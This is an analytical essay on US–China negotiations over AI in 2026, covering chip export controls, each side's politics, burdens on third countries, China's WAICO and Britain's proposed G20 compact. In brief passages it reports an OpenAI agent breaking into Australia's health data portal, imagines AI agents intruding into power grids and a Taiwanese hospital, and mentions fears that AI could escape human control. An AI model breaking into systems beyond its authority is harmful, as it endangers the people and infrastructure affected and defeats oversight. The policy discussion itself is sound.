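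Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that he said in Shenzhen that the United States would not permit global rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". Fox News reported the same week that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations. These remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own rules, but he did not offer to slow down in either one.

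Beijing was no more interested. In September it dismissed Dario Amodei's proposal to "pace" frontier development as unfair, and China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Chinese officials had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei's company, Anthropic, also supported keeping America's lead in AI.

Each government can then cite the other's refusal. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, told Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down. Of any Chinese promise to do so, he said "we don't have trust and we can't verify." His claim about verification is too strong for the largest data centres, which are hard to hide.

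The two governments also disagree about which dangers would justify slowing AI development. Chan explains in the September essay *China is scared of AI* that leading American companies are trying to use AI to build better AI, and that some of their leaders think the process could soon escape human control. Chinese companies are also trying to do this but believe that loss of control is still a long way off. Their government worries more about deepfakes of its leaders, chatbots that contradict its position on Taiwan, and threats to social stability. By slowing down, Beijing would give up growth now to prevent a danger that its officials expect much later, if at all.

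### Does an American lead help or hinder talks?

Bessent made clear in May that he thinks the American lead makes the talks possible. But Kyle Chan argues in his essay that a shortage of computing power slows Chinese companies' progress, which makes the danger seem far off, and that being behind makes them want to speed up. If he is right, export controls make China less willing to discuss a slowdown, apart from any anger they cause.

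McGuire said that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and that this competition complicates any talks on AI cooperation. If he is right, a bigger American lead might make talks easier, because China would have less to gain from racing. But it might also give the United States less reason to offer anything in return.

Chan and McGuire may both be right about the present gap of seven to nine months. It is large enough for Chinese developers to feel that the worst risks are an American problem for now, but small enough for them to hope to catch up. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends competing and cooperating at the same time, arguing that China will build advanced AI even if it stays behind.

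An American advance can also make China more careful, at least about dangers that have already appeared in an American model. When Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was much better at hacking, the Chinese quickly grasped what this meant for national security, according to Chan. The announcement probably did more to interest Beijing in cyber risks than a briefing on AI theory would have, but there is little sign that it made a slowdown more attractive.

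### Politics at home

The November rule exposed a split in Trump's cabinet. BIS made the unusual announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its rule. Politico reported that Bessent had pushed it through. Senator Maria Cantwell, a senior Democrat, had accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China, and Bessent had blamed the department for leaving Megaspeed, a chip company suspected of smuggling, off a trade blacklist. When a CNBC interviewer asked Bessent about divisions over China, he said that everyone was "committed to following President Trump's instructions".

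The United States and China have cooperated on AI safety while export controls were in force. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The two governments still held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Washington expanded the controls again in December. These events show that limited cooperation can coexist with export controls, but not that it will last.

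These divisions make it hard for Beijing to choose whom to work with in the administration. Garcia Herrero advised it to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier officials, but Bessent, who has done the most to keep the talks going, also wants tighter controls. Beijing's best remaining option is Trump himself, which probably explains why Xi greeted him at the airport in Shenzhen, something he had never done for a foreign leader. But an arrangement that depends on two leaders' friendship is fragile, and Trump has only two years left in office.

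Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press the administration to enforce or restore strict controls on advanced chips. Some Democrats also want much stronger action on safety. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. The new Congress could therefore make American AI safer but talks with Beijing harder, because China would resent new chip controls, though it would welcome an American pause.

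Beijing's domestic constraints are less visible. Chinese AI companies want to catch up, chipmakers such as Huawei gain when American chips are scarce, and no opposition party is demanding a pause. A Chinese official who recommended a pause would have to explain to both industries why they should stop while behind.

The next deadlines fall in January and February 2027. The trade truce expires on 10 January, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Comments on the chip rule close on 19 January, and data centres with large Chinese customers have until mid-February to get their licences. If the truce lapses, tariffs and mineral bans could return just as Chinese companies start losing their rented chips. Whether He Lifeng still sends officials to an AI session at that point would test Bessent's position much more than anything has so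 far.

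## How does a two-power arrangement affect other countries?

An AI arrangement between the United States and China can burden other countries without being aimed at any of them. The burden is small if the two governments only warn each other about accidents, larger if they set testing standards that others end up using, and largest if they agree to keep powerful AI away from other states. Only the last would clearly conflict with China's third-party principle, because that principle concerns an arrangement's purpose and most of the other burdens would be side effects.

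On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details, so it is unclear whether the guardrails would cover only American and Chinese companies or anyone who uses their models.

### Testing joint action against the principle

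The judgements in this table are inferences from how Chinese officials use the principle.

| Joint action | What outsiders might bear | Does it target a third state? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of AI incidents | Hearing about a danger late | No |
| Setting common testing standards | The cost of tests they did not design | Not unless the tests single out one country's products |
| Keeping dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists | Identity checks and police work | Only if a government is behind the group |
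| Keeping dangerous AI from other states | Loss of access | Yes |

AI agents are likely to break into systems in third countries, as an OpenAI agent did in 2026 when it got into Australia's health data portal. Suppose an American agent breaks into power companies in China and Vietnam through the same software flaw, and the United States alerts China. Vietnam benefits if Chinese engineers then stop the agent sooner, but neither government has promised to warn Vietnam. If the alert describes the flaw, Chinese intelligence also learns a way into Vietnamese networks before anyone has fixed it. The two governments could avoid most of these problems by leaving the flaw out of the alert and warning every affected country at the same time.

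No country would have a legal duty to adopt a US–China testing standard. But American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, so a bank in Kenya would probably buy a system that had passed only the tests in that standard. Tests written in English and Chinese could miss a model that gives dangerous answers in Swahili.

Testing would also take a larger share of smaller developers' revenue. If the full set of tests cost $5 million per model (an invented figure), a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on each release, while a company with $50 million would spend 10 per cent.

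Some Chinese commentators suspect Washington of wanting rules that favour the United States. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted in Asia Times (2026), argued before the September summit that the United States was using the talks to lock other nations into permanent disadvantage. Bessent's remark in May about rolling American practices out "to the world" gives the charge some support. But if China helped write the standard, other countries could make the same complaint about Beijing.

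An agreement to keep the strongest models from Iran, for example, would target a third state, whatever its wording. A general rule would be easier for China to defend. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, endorsed such a rule for nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on preventing the spread of these weapons. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed not to acquire them. Governments have no such treaty on AI, and they would give up far more by forgoing a model that also helps their hospitals and factories.

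The same declaration shows that Beijing will sometimes join the United States in criticising an outsider by name. It says the International Criminal Court "must not abuse" its jurisdiction. More than 100 countries belong to the court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest.

China's principle is also looser than the two countries' 2014 memorandum on military notifications, which protects third parties' interests. That protection covers effects as well as aims, so a testing standard that priced small developers out of the market might violate a similar provision. Including one in the next AI text would reassure other countries more than stating that the arrangement targets nobody.

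### Do criminals and terrorists count as third parties?

China's principle that cooperation should not target third parties probably does not cover terrorists or criminal groups. China's 2001 treaty with Russia uses the phrase "third country", and Chinese officials generally apply the principle to states. At the three-way meeting, Putin listed terrorism and cross-border organised crime among the three powers' shared interests, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

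The distinction is harder to maintain with hackers. North Korean hackers steal cryptocurrency, and the United States says the money funds the country's weapons. If Washington and Beijing agreed to deny "criminal groups" access to AI models capable of hacking, American officials would certainly want to include the North Koreans. China would then have to decide whether to treat North Korea, its treaty ally, as a third party.

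The two governments could also disagree about who is a terrorist, as they have over Uyghur militants. Negotiators would find it easier to agree on forbidden acts than on a list of groups. For example, they could ask developers to cut off any customer who uses a model to attack a power grid. Such a rule would still create work for other countries, whose police might have to find the customer and whose cloud companies might have to check identities. It would also fail with open-weight models.

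### Did AI come up with Putin?

AI came up when Trump, Xi and Putin met, but they did not agree on anything specific. Putin said afterwards that all three had broadly accepted the need to pay attention to some uses of AI so that these did not become security threats. The Russian news agency Prime overstated his remarks by writing in its headline that the leaders had "agreed" on the safe use of AI. None of the declaration's four points mentions AI.

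Russia's place in any AI arrangement is uncertain. Putin said that no country would have to carry out the meeting's decisions and that the three leaders had not agreed to meet regularly, according to Fakti's *Putin Calls Meeting with Trump and Xi Productive and Makes Important Admission*. The following day, Trump used the phrase "the two of us," which excluded Russia and every other country besides the United States and China.

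According to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, Xi said the three leaders agreed that major powers should take every country's legitimate security concerns seriously. This promise is more useful to other countries than non-targeting because it at least calls for considering their concerns. But it doesn't specify who decides which concerns are legitimate, and those countries were not present when the leaders agreed to it.

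### What worries allies and neighbours

The summit between Trump, Xi and Putin alarmed smaller countries, which feared that the three men wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Leaders including Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, worried that the three would redraw the international order without consulting smaller states. Reporters asked Putin whether the meeting was a "new Yalta", after the 1945 conference where Allied leaders discussed Europe's future. He replied that nobody had divided the world at Yalta either (Gândul's *Putin a afirmat că la Conferința de la Yalta din 1945*).

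France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, thought the three leaders disagreed about practically everything and so could not reach any agreement. He also objected that they had left out the European Union, which he ranks with the United States and China as one of the main global powers.

These complaints were about Ukraine and Europe's standing, so they are only indirect evidence of what allies think of the AI talks. Zelensky's objection had some effect. On the flight home, Trump said he agreed with it and would not make final decisions about the war without Zelensky, according to Mynet's *Dünyanın gözü Çin'deki Trump-Putin-Şi zirvesindeydi!*. Trump does not seem to have made a similar promise to anyone about AI.

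Japan has reason to worry about being left out of dealings between Washington and Beijing, because in July 1971 its prime minister learned of President Nixon's planned visit to China only minutes before the public did. An AI deal could affect Japan and South Korea more directly, because American troops are based in both. If Washington promised Beijing that a person would approve every major military operation, the promise could change how American and South Korean forces defend South Korea together, even though Seoul had not agreed to it. But South Korea would be safer if China kept the same promise.

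Allies sometimes want the two powers to be closer. In 2025 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, asked Xi to help restart dialogue between the two Koreas, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. A government in that position gains from better relations between Washington and Beijing, as long as it hears about the results in time.

Taiwan has the most to lose from a bargain between the United States and China, and is the least likely to be included in their talks. Beijing regards the island as part of China and objects when other governments deal with it as a state, so even an ordinary alert could cause trouble. If an American AI agent broke into a Taiwanese hospital's network and Washington reported it to Beijing through the channel, Washington would seem to accept that Beijing speaks for Taiwan. Washington would do better to call Taipei directly and keep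 the Beijing channel for incidents on the mainland.

Taiwan's larger fear is that the United States will make concessions over the island to get a deal with China. In 1982 the United States told Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to the island. Trump later called those sales a "very good negotiating chip", which makes that assurance look less secure. AI gives Beijing one more issue to bargain over.

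### The countries in the chip rule

US chip controls already burden third countries more than anything in the AI talks does. The November chip rule is aimed at China, but its licence requirement also applies to buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even those with no Chinese customers.

That week, Trump signed a trade agreement with Thailand in Manila, on his way to China. According to KJZZ, the document marked only a "substantial conclusion" of the talks, and some details were still unsettled. Thailand was negotiating better access to the American market just as American chips became harder to buy.

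The rule is easier on American companies that build data centres in the five countries. But Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies "build data centers outside of our country". If he meant it, American companies would not build new data centres there to replace the ones that local companies now find harder to equip. Such a ban would also conflict with his programme for exporting American AI.

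### The groups each power is building

Trump ordered that programme in July 2025. It invites groups of American companies to sell foreign buyers complete packages, from chips and data-centre equipment to models and applications, with help from federal lenders. One stated aim is to make other countries depend less on AI from America's adversaries. In December 2025 Washington also brought Japan, South Korea, Singapore and others into Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to Singapore, even though it is a partner in protecting the supply chain.

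China has been building a formal AI organisation with other countries. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi had promoted the year before. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty. China was therefore willing to sign a binding text to create its own AI group two months before it settled for unsigned statements with the United States. But the aims reported so far are general, such as keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and creating an organisation is much easier than accepting limits on AI.

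The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Pakistan, but also Indonesia and Brazil, which are not in any Chinese camp. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, counts 10 African and 12 Asian members. Some Chinese commentators say Washington sought AI talks because it feared losing ground after China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in Shanghai. Those 28 are probably the other signatories.

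Beijing offers members and other developing countries training as well as a vote. Xi promised 5,000 training places in AI over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also wants to work with ASEAN, the Arab League and the African Union. For a country with few engineers, the training may matter more than a rule about frontier models.

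WAICO gives China a group of its own at a time when the United States opposes regulating AI through international bodies. Officially, it is not directed against anyone, but commentators weaken that claim when they treat its membership as a score in a race. The American export programme is more openly directed at a rival. Both bring some benefit to the countries that take part, and a country can join WAICO and also buy American chips, as Indonesia and Brazil may try to do.

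### Britain's Manchester compact

Britain wants to bring more countries in through the G20, the group of large economies, whose presidency it holds in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September 2026 that Britain would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026)). On 30 November he gave MPs an outline of the proposed Manchester Compact, described in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. It has four parts:

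- people stay in control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong;
- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
- independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks;
- the public benefits from AI, for example in science and medicine.

In early December the compact was still only a British proposal, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan pointed out. Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, though he told MPs that waiting until then to agree safeguards would be too late. Britain is putting this international effort ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That may help Britain stay flexible in the negotiations, but it has no working law to show other countries.

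Washington and Beijing would both have to accept the compact, because the G20 works by consensus. According to Politico's reporting, summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, few people know what form it would take, and officials did not expect a separate AI session at the Miami summit in December. Some in the British government imagine starting with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One Labour MP called the approach a mess and said that neither power had any idea what Britain wanted.

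Burnham's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small G20 working groups drew up principles for each country to carry out at home. A similar compact on AI would probably also be non-binding. Conditions for cooperation are less favorable now than in 2008, when banks were already failing and governments badly needed each other's help.

Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker, but he announced an AI defence partnership with the Pentagon on the same day, so China could reasonably doubt his neutrality. Britain still has useful expertise, because its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for years, and Burnham wants to share that expertise more widely. But Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. If a close American ally can't always get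 access to the models, Brazil or Indonesia would have a harder time.

Working through the G20 would also bring in only some other countries. Its members include Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Indonesia, the European Union and the African Union, but not Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand.

### Should the two powers talk first?

The best argument for two-power talks is that an agreement among the other 190 or so countries will not make the strongest models much safer if American and Chinese companies carry on as before. Two governments can also move faster than 20 and share secrets that they would never show a large conference. In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Every other country was then invited to sign, and more than 100 did.

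China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Its government denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the nuclear powers' monopoly, and exploded its first nuclear bomb the next year. Chinese officials today should easily understand why a country might reject rules that two stronger countries wrote without it.

Other countries also control things the two powers need. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and data centres in Malaysia and Japan rent out computing power. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit large training runs, these governments would have to help enforce the limit and would probably want a say in it. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued more broadly that "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation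 organization* (2026)). But a forum of 190 countries is poorly suited to discussing urgent incidents, such as an intrusion that began an hour ago.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a compromise in which two powers draft an agreement and other countries can still change it. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts, and countries without nuclear weapons then won stronger promises on disarmament and access to civilian nuclear technology.

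The two governments could reasonably start the incident channel alone and add other countries once it works. They should consult others on testing standards while the text is still a draft. If China wants to say that an agreement to withhold models from other states targets nobody, those states need to consent from the start. G20 negotiators usually decide by about March what a summit will try to agree on. If Washington and Beijing have completed their own testing standard by then, they will probably offer it to the rest of the group as a finished text.
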